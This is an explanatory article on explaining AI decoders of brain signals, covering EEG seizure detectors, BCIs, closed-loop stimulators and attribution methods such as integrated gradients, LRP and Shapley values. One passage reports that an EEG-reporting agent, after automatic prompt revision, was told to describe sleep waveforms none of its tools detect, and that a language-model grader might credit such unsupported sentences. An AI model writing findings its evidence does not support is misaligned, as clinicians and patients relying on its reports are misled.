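# Explaining AI decoders of brain signals: can clinicians and patients understand or challenge their outputs?

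## Neural decoders, their uses and what it means to check one

A neural decoder is a computer model that turns recorded brain activity into output a person or machine can act on, such as a "seizure" label, a number, a cursor movement or a sentence. Most decoders work on the electroencephalogram (EEG), a recording of the brain's electrical activity, usually made with electrodes on the scalp. Others use signals from electrodes surgically placed on or inside the brain. Hospitals use decoders to search long recordings for seizures. Some implanted stimulators use decoders to adjust the pulses they deliver, and people with paralysis use them to move a cursor or produce text through a brain-computer interface (BCI).

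Developers almost always build a modern decoder by collecting recordings that experts have labelled and adjusting the model's internal numbers until its outputs match the labels, rather than by writing its rules by hand. Even if the finished model is very accurate, its developers may be unable to say why it labelled a particular stretch of EEG a seizure. Explainable AI is a research field that tries to supply the reasons. Whether those reasons help the doctor who acts on the output, or the patient affected by it, depends a good deal on what the decoder is for and what that person wants to do with the reasons.

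### From electrodes to an alarm

Many seizures in unconscious intensive care patients cause no jerking or stiffening and show up only on EEG, and expert consensus recommends continuous recording for patients at risk. Reading these recordings is the bottleneck. *Recasting Visual Language Models as EEG Foundation Models for Clinical Neurodiagnostics* (Zhou, Sergeeva and colleagues, 2026) cites an average of 38 minutes for a trained reader to page through 24 hours of EEG, and longer if the recording contains seizures. A decoder can process the signal as it arrives.

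SPaRCNet is a well-documented decoder for this job. Jing, Ge and colleagues built it from 6,095 EEGs of 2,711 patients at Massachusetts General Hospital, as described in *Development of Expert-Level Classification of Seizures and Rhythmic and Periodic Patterns* (2023). According to the paper's supplement, *Development of Expert-level Classification of Seizures and Other Highly Epileptiform Brain Activity* (2023), the network takes ten seconds of EEG at a time in 16 channels, each the voltage difference between two electrodes. At 200 measurements a second, each input is a grid of 16 by 2,000 numbers.

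Engineers usually clean such a signal before a model gets it. Filters take out slow drifts and fast electrical noise. Artefact removal takes out activity that does not come from the brain, mostly from eyes and muscles. A common method splits the recording into component signals and deletes the ones that look like blinks or muscle tension. This cleaning can change what the decoder is decoding. Kessler, Enge and Skeide (2025), in *How EEG preprocessing shapes decoding performance*, prepared the same recordings, from seven experiments with 40 volunteers, in 2,592 different ways and trained decoders on each version. Artefact removal generally made the decoders worse. In one experiment the volunteers looked for a target on the left or right of a screen, and their eyes probably drifted towards it, so eye movements alone revealed the answer. In another they pressed a button with the left or right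 hand, and muscle activity revealed which. Such a decoder gets the right answer while relying little on brain activity, and the artefacts raise its accuracy score. These were laboratory tasks, but the same problem can arise wherever an artefact tends to accompany the label.

Decoders then process the clean signal in one of two ways. In the older approach, engineers choose features, which are quantities computed from the signal. *Artificial intelligence in electroencephalography analysis for epilepsy diagnosis and management* (Wang, Yuan and Jing, 2025) describes a pipeline that splits the EEG into frequency bands, measures how irregular and how variable each band is, and passes the most useful measurements to a classifier. A feature such as "fuzzy entropy" may mean little to a doctor, but she can look up its definition. In the newer approach, a deep network takes the raw grid. SPaRCNet passes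 it through seven blocks of layers, each of which applies small numerical filters to the output of the one before, and reduces the segment to 255 numbers that have no names or definitions. The last layer uses these numbers to calculate six probabilities: one for seizure, four for seizure-like patterns that can also harm the brain, and one for "other".

A rule must turn the network's six probabilities into a single diagnosis. Suppose the network gives 40% to seizure and 35% to lateralised periodic discharges, a pattern of sharp waves that repeat on one side of the head. The obvious rule picks the highest probability, which gives "seizure". The researchers also tried a rule that picks the runner-up whenever the gap is smaller than a set threshold, which can change the label for the same segment to "periodic discharges". They chose the thresholds by trying 10,000 random sets and keeping the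 one that brought the model's agreement with experts closest to the experts' agreement with each other. An explanation of the network alone can therefore miss the step that decided the label.

A decoder's label usually passes through one more rule before anyone acts on it. Clarity, a bedside system sold by the company Ceribell, classifies ten-second stretches of EEG and calculates the "seizure burden", the share of the last five minutes that contained seizure activity. *Point-of-Care EEG for Non-Convulsive Seizure and Status Epilepticus* describes an alert that goes off when the burden exceeds 90%, which means at least four and a half minutes of seizure. A single three-minute seizure raises no alert, by design, because the system looks for prolonged seizures. *Assessing the performance of artificial intelligence in detecting electrographic status epilepticus* describes a second monitor that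 runs in parallel and turns positive after ten continuous minutes of seizure or when seizures fill at least 20% of any hour. A nurse could learn these rules quickly, but she can't inspect the classification of each ten-second stretch.

Both ends of this pipeline are changing. At the input end, Zhou and colleagues plotted EEG as images and fine-tuned general vision-language models, which handle images and text, to read them. On four-second segments that might contain epileptic discharges, a fairly small model reached a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on each class) of 0.835, against 0.763 for the best model with EEG-specific pretraining. It also did better with traces in a standard clinical layout than with plots of frequency over time. At the output end, *ERIA* (2026) presents an agent in which a language model runs signal-processing tools over a whole recording and writes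 the report, with a record of the tools it used. That record helps anyone checking the work, but the report itself is still an output, even where it sounds like an explanation.

### Who sees the output, and what a mistake costs

| Use | Who sees the output first | How soon it takes effect |
|---|---|---|
| EEG reading in hospital | A neurologist or the bedside team | Minutes to hours, normally after someone has looked |
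| Seizure warning | The patient or a carer | Seconds to minutes |
| Closed-loop stimulation | Usually nobody; a clinician may review the settings later | At once, inside the device |
| BCI for movement or speech | The user | At once, as a movement or a word |

In hospital, both missed seizures and false alarms can harm patients. Jing and colleagues note that prolonged seizures can damage the brain and contribute to deaths in hospital. *Point-of-Care Electroencephalography in Acute Neurological Care* summarises a 2023 series of 21 comatose patients, recorded after cardiac arrest, in which a specialist found seizures in four and version 4 of the Clarity algorithm detected none. Researchers have since tested version 7. A false positive can lead to aggressive treatment the patient doesn't need. *Iatrogenic harm in functional neurological disorder* collects cases of people with functional seizures,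 which resemble epileptic ones but have a different cause, whom emergency doctors treated as epileptic. In one group of 80 such patients, doctors intubated 15%. Those were human errors, but a false alarm from a machine makes a worried doctor more likely to make the same mistake.

Outside the emergency room, the harm develops more slowly. *Computer-assisted analysis of routine EEG to identify hidden biomarkers of epilepsy* estimates that about one in five epilepsy diagnoses is wrong. A person with a false diagnosis may live for years with job restrictions, drug side effects and stigma, while someone diagnosed late risks injury, a road accident or death.

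Seizure detectors can be highly sensitive and still raise too many false alarms. Wang and colleagues list one with a sensitivity of 97% and 0.487 false detections an hour, or nearly twelve a day, and few people would keep it switched on. Forecasting a seizure before it begins is harder. One network in the same review reached roughly 70 to 75% sensitivity and 70% specificity, and it needed at least one recorded seizure from each patient for calibration. Patients also can't easily investigate an alarm, because EEG devices generally share their data with expert reviewers only daily or over several days, according to a National Institutes of Health release, *Patients Talk Back to Epilepsy Monitors in Real Time* (2026).

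In closed-loop stimulation, no person reads the decoder's output before the device acts on it. An ordinary "open-loop" deep brain stimulator treats conditions such as Parkinson's disease with pulses from implanted electrodes, which a clinician sets at one visit and which stay the same until the next. A closed-loop device senses brain activity and changes its own stimulation in response, so a decoding error becomes a treatment error. The device may deliver an unneeded pulse or miss a needed one, possibly while the patient is driving. Schopp, Starke and Ienca (2026), in *Explainability in AI-enabled medical neurotechnology*, also point out that implants have little memory, computing power or battery to spare, and that an explanation computed on the device would draw on all three.

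BCIs are unusual among uses of neural decoders because the user already knows the right answer. Someone who meant to move a cursor left can see without an expert's help that it went right. Such an error may cause only a second's irritation, but it may also put a robotic arm in the wrong place or present other people with a sentence the user never intended. A user who cannot speak or type may have no way to object to an error except through the decoder itself.

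### Two layers of opacity

Suppose a model for heart disease flags a patient partly because of a blood pressure of 190. The doctor can't see how the model weighed that number, but she knows what it means and can measure it again. In *Clinician perspectives on explainability in AI-driven closed-loop neurotechnology*, an interview study, Schopp, Starke and Ienca (2025) argue that brain signals don't give her an input she can understand and check in this way. They call this problem "dual-layer opacity", because the input is opaque as well as the calculation. If an explanation method indicates that channel 7 mattered most between the third and fourth second, the doctor has to interpret that finding as well as the model's output.

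The argument is strongest for implants. A deep brain stimulator may record local field potentials, the summed electrical activity around a buried electrode, and few clinicians have any training in reading them. The argument needs some qualification for scalp EEG, because members of one medical subspecialty read EEG by eye and the input isn't opaque to them.

It is contestable, though. In *Interrater Reliability of Expert Electroencephalographers Identifying Seizures and Rhythmic and Periodic Patterns* (Jing, Ge and colleagues, 2023), a companion study to the SPaRCNet paper, 30 specialists sorted 50,697 ten-second segments into the same six classes. Any two specialists agreed on average 52% of the time, and a specialist agreed with the group consensus 65% of the time. According to the analysis, most of the disagreement came from different thresholds and little from differences in skill. The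 specialists saw much the same thing, but some were quicker to call it a seizure.

A decoder's output is harder to check than a blood pressure reading. When a neurologist and SPaRCNet disagree, one of them may be wrong, or they may just have different cut-offs. The usual tie-breaker is a majority vote of experts, which is also how the training labels were chosen. *The present and future of seizure detection, prediction, and forecasting* points out that such a vote may not match what electrodes inside the skull would have recorded.

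### Understand, detect, override, contest

If the alarm goes off for the intensive care patient described earlier, "checking" it could mean at least four things, each requiring different information.

The doctor may want to *understand* the alarm by learning which parts of the recording produced the score and which threshold turned the score into an alert. The threshold is easy to provide if the manufacturer discloses the rule. Identifying the relevant parts of the recording requires explanation methods, which developers of closed-loop devices seldom build in. Such an explanation can be judged by its *faithfulness*, which is how well it matches what the model computed, or by its *plausibility*, which is how well it fits what an expert expects. If the button-press decoder from Kessler and colleagues' experiments ran largely on muscle activity, a faithful explanation would highlight that activity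 and disappoint a neuroscientist. An explanation that highlighted the brain's motor areas would fit her expectations but be false. A doctor at the bedside can judge only plausibility, because establishing faithfulness requires tests on the model itself.

Or the doctor may only want to *detect* whether the alarm is wrong. She then needs evidence from outside the model, such as the raw EEG and someone competent to read it, a check for loose electrodes, or a look at the patient. An explanation can help if it draws her attention to an artefact, but it isn't necessary, just as the BCI user didn't need one to see that the cursor was going the wrong way.

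To *override* the output, she needs a control that works and enough time to use it. The SPaRCNet supplement describes a trial of this. Software grouped each of 15 long recordings into 50 clusters of similar segments, and one expert accepted or replaced the model's label for each cluster. Reviewing twelve hours of EEG took 2.12 minutes on average. This saves a lot of time, but at about two and a half seconds per cluster, the expert has little time to understand anything. The researchers did not report how many of the model's errors the expert caught. In a closed-loop implant, nobody can approve each pulse, so the override has to be an off switch or limits that a clinician sets in advance.

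*Contesting* comes later, and is often done by the patient. Suppose the alarm led to an epilepsy diagnosis, and the patient lost his driving licence as a result. He wants a review, and a correction if the review supports him. For this he needs a stored recording that a second specialist can read, the software version and threshold settings used at the time, a note of who acted on the output, and someone with the authority to change the record. A map of influential channels might support his case, but it would be of very little use without the recording.

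Accuracy describes a model's record over many cases on a particular test. It doesn't explain why the model raised a particular alarm, although it is one of several kinds of information often presented as explanation. Accuracy also depends heavily on the choice of test. *Rewiring the brain* compares accuracies of 99.9 to 100% on two small benchmark collections with 88.3% for SCORE-AI, a system that reads routine clinical EEGs, on recordings from several hospitals.

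Calibrated confidence comes closer to assessing the individual case. A model is well calibrated if, for example, about 40% of the segments to which it gives a 40% probability of seizure are seizures. Calibration is separate from the ability to tell patterns apart. SPaRCNet outperformed only four of the 20 experts in the test at recognising lateralised periodic discharges, yet its calibration for that pattern was better than that of all 20. The test measured calibration against the share of experts who had voted for the pattern, so good calibration here means that the model's probabilities follow the spread of expert opinion. It is still useful for detecting errors, because a doctor with limited time can start with the segments where the model is uncertain.

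Disclosing the training data lets doctors check whether a model learned from patients like theirs. SPaRCNet's training and test recordings all came from a single hospital. For a doctor elsewhere, with different equipment and patients, that fact could be more useful than many heatmaps.

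## How explanations of EEG models are computed

The heatmaps come from attribution methods, which score each part of a recording by how much it contributed to the model's output. Most are post hoc, meaning they run on a trained model without changing it. For SPaRCNet, the input x is a ten-second, 16-by-2,000 grid of voltages, xᵢ is any one of those 32,000 voltages, and f(x) is the model's score for "seizure". An attribution method produces a number Rᵢ for each voltage or group of voltages, and software colours the grid by these numbers.

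Someone first has to choose f, the output to explain, because a map for "seizure" will differ from a map for "lateralised periodic discharges" on the same segment. Engineers usually explain the raw score a network calculates just before converting its scores into probabilities, according to *Compensated Integrated Gradients for Reliable Explanation of Electroencephalogram Signal Classification* (Kawai, Tachikawa and colleagues, 2022).

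### Gradients

The simplest method measures how fast the score changes when one voltage changes slightly:

Rᵢ = |∂f/∂xᵢ|

Training a network already requires derivatives, so the same software can produce all 32,000 values in one backward pass. *An empirical comparison of deep learning explainability approaches for EEG* (Sujatha Ravindran and Contreras-Vidal, 2023) found that these gradient maps, also called saliency maps, were the most common kind in the EEG literature it searched. The vertical bars in the formula remove the sign, so evidence for a seizure and evidence against it look the same on the map.

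Sensitivity isn't the same as contribution, either. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, use the example of two investments whose value after ten years is 1.05x₁ + 10x₂. The gradients are 1.05 and 10, which makes the second look far more important. But if someone puts 1,000 euros into the first and 10 into the second, the first supplies 1,050 euros of the total and the second only 100. Input times gradient gives these amounts:

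Rᵢ = xᵢ × ∂f/∂xᵢ

The multiplication makes Rᵢ zero wherever the EEG voltage crosses zero, even if the network relies heavily on the wave. A 4 Hz rhythm crosses zero eight times a second, so the map is striped.

Both methods also use the slope at a single point. Suppose a strong rhythm has pushed the seizure score so high that a little more or less of it makes no difference. The slope is then close to zero and the map is almost blank, although the rhythm produced the score. Integrated gradients, which *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017) introduced, avoids this by starting from a baseline b, an input meant to contain no information, and blending it step by step into the real recording. The software averages the gradient over these steps and multiplies it by the total change in each voltage:

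Rᵢ = (xᵢ − bᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ dα, with the gradient taken at b + α(x − b)

The scores add up to f(x) − f(b), a property called completeness. If the model outputs 0.1 for the baseline and 0.9 for the segment, the scores in the map add up to exactly 0.8.

Choosing the baseline is harder for EEG than for photographs, where a black image often works. The usual EEG baseline is a flat line at zero in every channel, which Kawai and colleagues argue is often unsuitable. Flat channels occur in real recordings, typically because something is wrong, and the signal-quality tool in *ERIA* flags them as a fault. A network may therefore respond to a flat line as something abnormal rather than as an absence of information.

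Kawai and colleagues propose correcting integrated gradients with Shapley values, a slower method explained below. They calculate both for one recording and add the difference to the integrated gradients of every other recording. The reasoning holds if the network processes each electrode separately and only adds up the results at the end. Many EEG networks mix electrodes early, so for them the correction is an approximation.

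### Working backwards through the layers

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts with the output score and passes it back one layer at a time. Each unit divides its share, or "relevance", among the units that fed it, in proportion to what each supplied:

rᵢ = Σⱼ (zᵢⱼ / Σₖ zₖⱼ) × rⱼ, where zᵢⱼ = xᵢ × wᵢⱼ

Here zᵢⱼ is the activity of unit i multiplied by the weight of its connection to unit j. If a unit has relevance 0.6 and received 3 from one input and 1 from another, it passes 0.45 back to the first and 0.15 to the second. Some versions add a small constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by a number close to zero, and others distribute the relevance by a different rule, which changes the map.

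*Interpretable Deep Neural Networks for Single-Trial EEG Classification* (Sturm, Bach and colleagues, 2016) was the first paper to apply LRP to EEG. Its networks classified recordings from ten people who imagined moving a hand or a foot. For every trial, LRP gave each channel a relevance score at each of 301 time points, positive for evidence supporting the chosen class and negative for evidence against it. When the classification was confident and correct, relevance was concentrated in small areas where a neuroscientist would expect movement-related activity. When it was wrong or uncertain, some of the relevance lay at the front and back of the head, which may reflect eye movements and visual activity.

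DeepLIFT makes a similar backward pass but works with differences from a reference recording. The software first runs the reference through the network and notes the activity of every unit, then divides the relevance according to how far each input has moved from its reference value:

rᵢ = Σⱼ [(zᵢⱼ − z̄ᵢⱼ) / Σₖ (zₖⱼ − z̄ₖⱼ)] × rⱼ

The reference raises the same problem as the baseline in integrated gradients. *EEGNet* (2016), which describes a compact network for BCIs, used zeros.

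Some of these methods give the same or similar results in certain networks. Ancona and colleagues proved that the standard LRP rule is identical to input times gradient in networks built only from rectified linear units, which pass on positive values and block negative ones. If such a network also has no added constants, DeepLIFT with a zero reference gives the same map. DeepLIFT is also usually a good approximation of integrated gradients, but not in networks that multiply the outputs of units together. Three methods may therefore produce matching maps because they perform the same calculation. This matters for studies such as *EEG-Xplain* (Ma and Wang, 2026), which applies six explanation methods to large pretrained EEG models and counts agreement between methods as a sign of robustness. One of the six, Gradient-SHAP, is an extension of another, integrated gradients.

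*Grad-CAM* (2016) takes its map from a layer inside the network. A convolutional layer slides small filters along the recording, and each filter k produces a feature map Aₖ showing where it responded. The software averages the gradient of the score over each feature map to get a weight aₖ, then adds up the weighted maps:

L = ReLU(Σₖ aₖ × Aₖ)

ReLU sets negative values to zero, so a Grad-CAM map shows only evidence in favour of the class. The map is also coarse, because developers normally compute it from the last convolutional layer, which tends to have far fewer time steps than the recording. In EEG, that layer may also no longer keep the electrodes separate. One network that Kawai and colleagues tested combines the electrodes in its second layer, so a map from any later layer could show when something mattered but not where on the head. Ma and Wang describe a similar problem in transformers,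 which process a recording in patches and have no layer that corresponds directly to positions on the scalp.

### Altering the recording

Occlusion needs no access to the inside of the network. The analyst hides part of the recording, runs the model again and notes how far the score falls:

Rᵢ = f(x) − f(x with part i masked)

The result depends heavily on the size of the mask. When Ancona and colleagues covered parts of a photograph with grey squares, the map highlighted the main subject only with the larger squares. Similarly, hiding a fifth of a second of a ten-second seizure rhythm may not change the model's output. Sujatha Ravindran and Contreras-Vidal add that if the model combines evidence from distant parts of the recording, the analyst must know this beforehand to design a mask that covers all of that evidence.

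The analyst also has to replace the removed signal with something. In their masking tests, Ma and Wang replace a channel with its own average and a stretch of time with random noise of the same mean and variance. Ellis, Lapera Sancho and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying EEG Biomarkers of Depression with Novel Explainable Deep Learning Architectures*, set whole channels to zero. They would have preferred to leave mains hum in the channels, which looks more like a real loose electrode, but earlier filtering had removed those frequencies from their dataset. Unlike Ma and Wang, they measured the change in the model's accuracy over a whole test set. This shows which channels the model depends on in general but can't explain one patient's alarm.

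LIME, from Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, masks many parts at once. For EEG, an analyst might cut the segment into 80 pieces, one for every two seconds of every channel. The software switches random sets of pieces off, runs the model on each altered recording, and fits a simple formula to the results:

g(z′) = w₀ + Σᵢ wᵢz′ᵢ, with weights that minimise Σ π(z) × (f(z) − g(z′))²

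Each z′ᵢ is 1 if piece i is present and 0 if it is masked. The factor π(z) gives more influence to altered recordings that stay close to the original. The weights wᵢ are the explanation, and a limit on how many can be nonzero keeps it short. The analyst chooses the pieces, what replaces the masked ones, the limit, and how quickly influence falls with distance from the original.

LIME can't express everything a model might use. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that calls sepia-toned photographs "retro", which no list of present and absent patches can explain. Diffuse slowing of the EEG is a comparable case, because it affects most channels for minutes at a time. But the software can measure how well the simple formula fits the model's outputs, and Ribeiro and colleagues suggest showing this to the user.

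### Shapley values and counterfactuals

Masking one part of the input at a time gives misleading results when a model relies on a combination of parts. Consider a hypothetical seizure detector that uses two features, a regular rhythm and a high amplitude. Its score is 0.1 with neither, 0.3 with rhythm only, 0.2 with amplitude only and 0.9 with both. When both are present, removing rhythm lowers the score by 0.7 and removing amplitude lowers it by 0.6. These drops add up to 1.3, but the two features together raised the score by only 0.8.

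Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide winnings among players who cooperated. The method adds the features in every possible order and averages what each contributes:

| Order | Contribution of rhythm | Contribution of amplitude |
|---|---|---|
| Rhythm first | 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2 | 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6 |
| Amplitude first | 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7 | 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1 |
| Average | 0.45 | 0.35 |

The averages add up to 0.8, as they should. For M features the general formula is

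φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M!] × [f(S with i) − f(S)]

where the sum runs over every set S of features that leaves out i. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, named their version SHAP. They showed that only Shapley values meet three conditions together: the scores add up to the output, a missing feature gets nothing, and a feature's score never falls when the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much in every combination.

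Shapley values can lose information despite those guarantees. Rhythm alone adds 0.2 and amplitude alone adds 0.1. The other 0.5 appears only when both are present, and the method splits it evenly between them. A second detector could start at 0.1 and simply add 0.45 for rhythm and 0.35 for amplitude, which would give identical Shapley values for this patient. A doctor who saw only those two values couldn't tell which detector she had, even though, with an alarm threshold of 0.5, rhythm alone would set off the second detector (at 0.55) but not the first (at 0.3).

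Exact Shapley values quickly become impractical to calculate as the number of features grows. Two features need four runs of the model, 16 channels need 65,536, and 32,000 separate voltages would need far too many to compute. Kernel SHAP approximates the values using LIME's regression, with weights chosen so that the solution matches the Shapley values. Deep SHAP approximates them by adapting DeepLIFT's backward pass.

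Most models can't run with a feature missing, so its value has to be replaced. Lundberg and Lee average over values from other recordings, and the version that is easier to compute treats the features as independent. Neighbouring electrodes are far from independent because they pick up much of the same activity. Combining one patient's left temporal channel with another patient's remaining channels can produce an EEG that no single head would generate, but the model's score for it is still included in the average.

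A counterfactual explanation is an altered recording instead of a set of scores. The software looks for the recording x′ closest to x for which f(x′) falls below the alarm threshold. In the example above, removing either the rhythm or the high amplitude would have prevented the alarm, so there are two correct answers. The designer has to define "closest" and decide which changes are allowed. Without limits, the search may produce scattered, tiny voltage changes that bring the output below the threshold but mean nothing to a neurologist. Counterfactuals could suit a patient who wants to know what would have led to a different result, but *Explainable artificial intelligence approaches for brain-computer interfaces* (Rajpura, Cecotti and Meena, 2023), a review of 84 studies, describes this approach as unexplored.

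### From voltages to frequencies and sources

Most of these methods, when applied to raw EEG, score individual time points and channels. Neurologists instead describe patterns, such as 2 Hz slowing over the left temporal lobe or spike-and-wave discharges. Shama, Amornsirikul and Venkataraman (2026), in *EEG-PRISM*, point out that scores for single milliseconds don't match patterns that last much longer, and that scores for single channels can mislead because signals from different electrodes are strongly correlated.

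Kechris, Dan and Atienza (2025), in *Time series saliency maps*, illustrate the problem using a network simple enough to understand completely. The network separates waves of about 1 Hz from waves of about 4 Hz, using one filter that passes frequencies below 2.5 Hz and another that passes those above. Integrated gradients computed over time highlighted regularly spaced points, from which it was hard to tell what the network was doing. The same method computed over frequencies highlighted a single component, at 1 Hz for one wave and 4 Hz for the other. For a simplified version of the network, they also proved that the frequency's score equals the network's output, which is the wave's amplitude times the filter's gain at that frequency, divided by π.

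To get frequency scores from a model that takes voltages, Kechris and colleagues use a transform T that rewrites the recording as components, z = T(x), and can be reversed without loss. The Fourier transform, which expresses a signal as a sum of waves, is one example. Because x = T⁻¹(z), the model's score is also a function of the components, f(T⁻¹(z)). In effect, the software places the reverse transform in front of the network as an extra layer and calculates integrated gradients for the new inputs:

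Rᵢ = (zᵢ − bᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(T⁻¹(z))/∂zᵢ dα

Fourier components are complex numbers that encode the strength and timing of each wave, so the full version takes twice the real part of the product inside the integral. The scores still add up to f(x) − f(b). An analyst can therefore sum the scores between 8 and 13 Hz to get a single score for the alpha band.

The transform doesn't have to involve frequency. Kechris and colleagues also explained a seizure detector using independent component analysis, which splits a signal into statistically independent components and is often used to remove artefacts. Of 19 components, the highest-scoring one contained most of the seizure, a spike-and-wave pattern at about 4.5 Hz. Components dominated by muscle activity scored close to zero. This result helps a neurologist who worries that the detector reacted to a clenched jaw. Deleting the top component changed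 the seizure probability by 0.177 on average, compared with 0.0083 for a random component. That supports the ranking, although 0.177 is a modest drop for the top component, perhaps because other components also carried part of the seizure.

Shama and colleagues start from scores that another method has already calculated and convert them. If x = Wz, where W is a fixed table of weights, the new scores are

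Rᵢ(new) = zᵢ × Σⱼ Wⱼᵢ × (Rⱼ / xⱼ)

For frequencies, W consists of sines and cosines. For locations inside the brain, W describes how activity at each source spreads to each electrode. Locating sources is much less reliable because there are many more possible sources than electrodes, so many source patterns fit the same scalp recording. Software has to select one using extra assumptions, and any error in that selection carries over into the explanation. In simulations, the method recovered frequencies almost perfectly but locations with 69.2% accuracy. In real epilepsy recordings, it identified the region where the seizure began with 50% accuracy.

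A cruder approach removes a frequency band and checks what changes. Ma and Wang filter one band out of one channel and use the result as the baseline for integrated gradients. The scores must add up to f(x) − f(x without the band), so running the model twice would give the same total. This makes the method a form of occlusion, with a filter as the mask. Ellis and colleagues set all Fourier components in a band to zero and again measured accuracy over the whole test set. The results also depend on where each band begins and ends. Ma and Wang count 13 to 30 Hz as beta, while Ellis and colleagues count 12 to 25 Hz, so activity at 27 Hz is beta in one analysis and gamma in the other.

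The output of such an analysis can be compact. *Comparing Post-Hoc Explainable AI Methods for Interpreting Black-Box EEG Models* (2026) presents Deep SHAP scores for a depression classifier as a grid of brain regions and frequency bands. Beta activity mattered for both patients and controls, and slower frontal activity scored higher in the patients. A clinician can read this grid more easily than 32,000 coloured cells, but it still doesn't show which waveform was involved. An epileptic spike lasts less than a tenth of a second and spreads across many frequencies, so a frequency map blurs it. Kechris and colleagues also warn that a badly chosen transform will produce a clean-looking but misleading map.

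### Models that need no separate explainer

Some models are simple enough to read directly. In a linear model, the score is b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …, and each term wⱼxⱼ is the contribution of feature j. If the features are independent, the Shapley value of feature j is its weight times its distance from its average, wⱼ(xⱼ − mean of xⱼ). A small decision tree can be read as a short series of questions, such as whether the dominant rhythm is faster than 2.5 Hz and whether it lasts longer than ten seconds.

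A simpler model is not necessarily less accurate. Sturm and colleagues compared their network with a standard linear method that finds weighted combinations of electrodes and feeds their power into a linear rule. The linear method was more accurate for eight of the ten people, though the network was small by current standards. But the linear method's electrode patterns describe a whole class of trials, whereas Sturm and colleagues wanted to know what had happened in a particular trial.

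Models become unreadable as they grow. Ribeiro and colleagues note that nobody can follow a linear model in which hundreds or thousands of features contribute significantly, even if every weight is visible. Tree-based models have the same problem. One of the tools in *ERIA* classifies 2.5-second stretches of EEG with XGBoost, which adds up the outputs of many trees. A person could read any single tree but could not follow how they all combine. Visible weights can also mislead, because a model may give one channel a large weight only to cancel noise in another.

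A compromise is to make part of a deep network readable. An ordinary first-layer filter consists of dozens of learned numbers with no obvious meaning. SincNet, a design that Sujatha Ravindran and Contreras-Vidal describe, learns only two numbers for each filter, a lower cut-off frequency f₁ and an upper one f₂. A fixed formula generates the rest:

h(n) = [sin(2πf₂n) − sin(2πf₁n)] / (πn)

Here n is the number of time steps from the centre of the filter. If the trained cut-offs correspond to 8 and 12 Hz, they show that the filter passes alpha activity.

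Ellis and colleagues let their network learn filters without restricting them to fixed frequency bands. Each filter covered half a second, long enough for the researchers to calculate afterwards which frequencies it passed. Because a pattern from a single training run might be an accident, they trained the network 50 times on different splits of the data and sorted the resulting 1,000 filters into three groups. In one version, the network then reduced each channel to a single number and fed these numbers into a linear rule, so the last step was readable too. This version was slightly less accurate than an ordinary network. Filters restricted to fixed bands would be even easier to read, but Ellis and colleagues object that they limit what the model can learn from the raw signal.

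Readable filters show what enters the later layers, but not what those layers do with it. Prototype models compare a new recording with stored real examples and are meant to make that comparison visible.

### Explanations in words

Since late 2025, several research groups have used language models to describe EEG in sentences, as neurologists do in their reports. How much these sentences reveal about a model's decision depends on the language model's input.

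Some EEG models give their decision as text. *Neural Signals Generate Clinical Notes in the Wild* (Pradeepkumar, Chen and Sun, 2026) describes CELM, a model trained on 9,922 clinical reports and about 11,000 hours of matching EEG. CELM converts a recording into internal numbers and generates a report from them. *NeuroNarrator* (2026) likewise presents a model that describes short segments in text instead of assigning a label. When such a model writes "left temporal slowing", the calculation behind those words is as opaque as the one behind a label. The words give a neurologist more to check against the trace, but they don't show which part of the signal led to them. Clinical experts rated CELM's reports favourably, which is evidence of the reports' quality but doesn't show how the model arrived at them.

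Other systems put separate tools between the signal and the text. *EEGAgent* (2025) describes a system that analyses ten-second windows, enters the findings in a structured template, and turns the template into prose using either fixed wording or a language model. Fixed wording links the text more closely to the findings, because each phrase corresponds to an entry. A language model can make the text smoother but may add something that no entry supports.

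The language model in *ERIA* receives only the measurements and probabilities that its tools return, not the waveform. It calls these tools about 47 times per recording on average. A reader with the log could trace a finding of "seizure-like activity" to a particular tool and time interval, but no further, because several of the tools are themselves opaque networks. For example, the tool that screens for slowing and seizure-like activity is SPaRCNet with a new final layer.

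The log also can't guarantee that a tool output supports every sentence in the report. The researchers used a second language model to improve the system's instructions automatically, and the new version told the system to look for sleep spindles, K-complexes and vertex waves, which are sleep waveforms that none of its tools detects. The researchers disclosed the error and left it in place for their tests. Their scoring might not have caught the resulting unsupported sentences, because another language model compared each finished report with a physician's report without seeing the tool outputs. An unsupported sentence could earn credit if the physician had happened to write the same thing. The average score rose from 0.505 to 0.602 out of 1 with the new instructions.

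Ma and Wang use a language model to explain an existing classifier. The language model receives the most important channels, time intervals and frequency bands from the attribution methods and turns them into a report for clinicians. Any error in the attribution scores passes into the report, and the language model can introduce more. Its instructions also require it to relate the scores to what is known about brain regions and rhythms, which favours a plausible account whether or not it is faithful. Ma and Wang tested the scores but not the text. A direct test of the text would be to give the language model altered scores and check whether its account changes to match.

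## Theory and simulation: what a relevance score can show

Nobody knows the correct explanation for a real EEG, so researchers also test explanation methods on cases where they do know it. Some cases are small enough to solve on paper, and others are artificial recordings in which the researchers chose where to put the signal. Much of this work goes back to Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), who warned in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* that the channels a linear decoder uses may not be the channels that contain the brain signal.

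### A decoder that subtracts noise

Suppose a decoder has to recover a brain signal s from two electrodes. Channel 1 records the signal plus some noise d, such as the heartbeat, and channel 2 records only the noise:

x₁ = s + d

x₂ = d

Let s and d be independent, each with an average of 0 and a variance of 1. The ideal decoder subtracts the second channel from the first:

f(x) = x₁ − x₂ = s

The weights are 1 and −1, so the decoder relies on both channels equally, although channel 2 contains none of the signal. A decoder that had only channel 2 could do no better than guess. But without channel 2, the noise would stay in the output, and the output's correlation with the signal would drop from 1 to about 0.71.

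Statisticians call an input like channel 2 a suppressor variable. It carries no information about the target but helps the model cancel noise in another input. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2024) gives a medical example. A disease may be related to blood pressure but not to age. Since normal blood pressure depends on age, a good model will use the patient's age to correct the reading, so age will look important.

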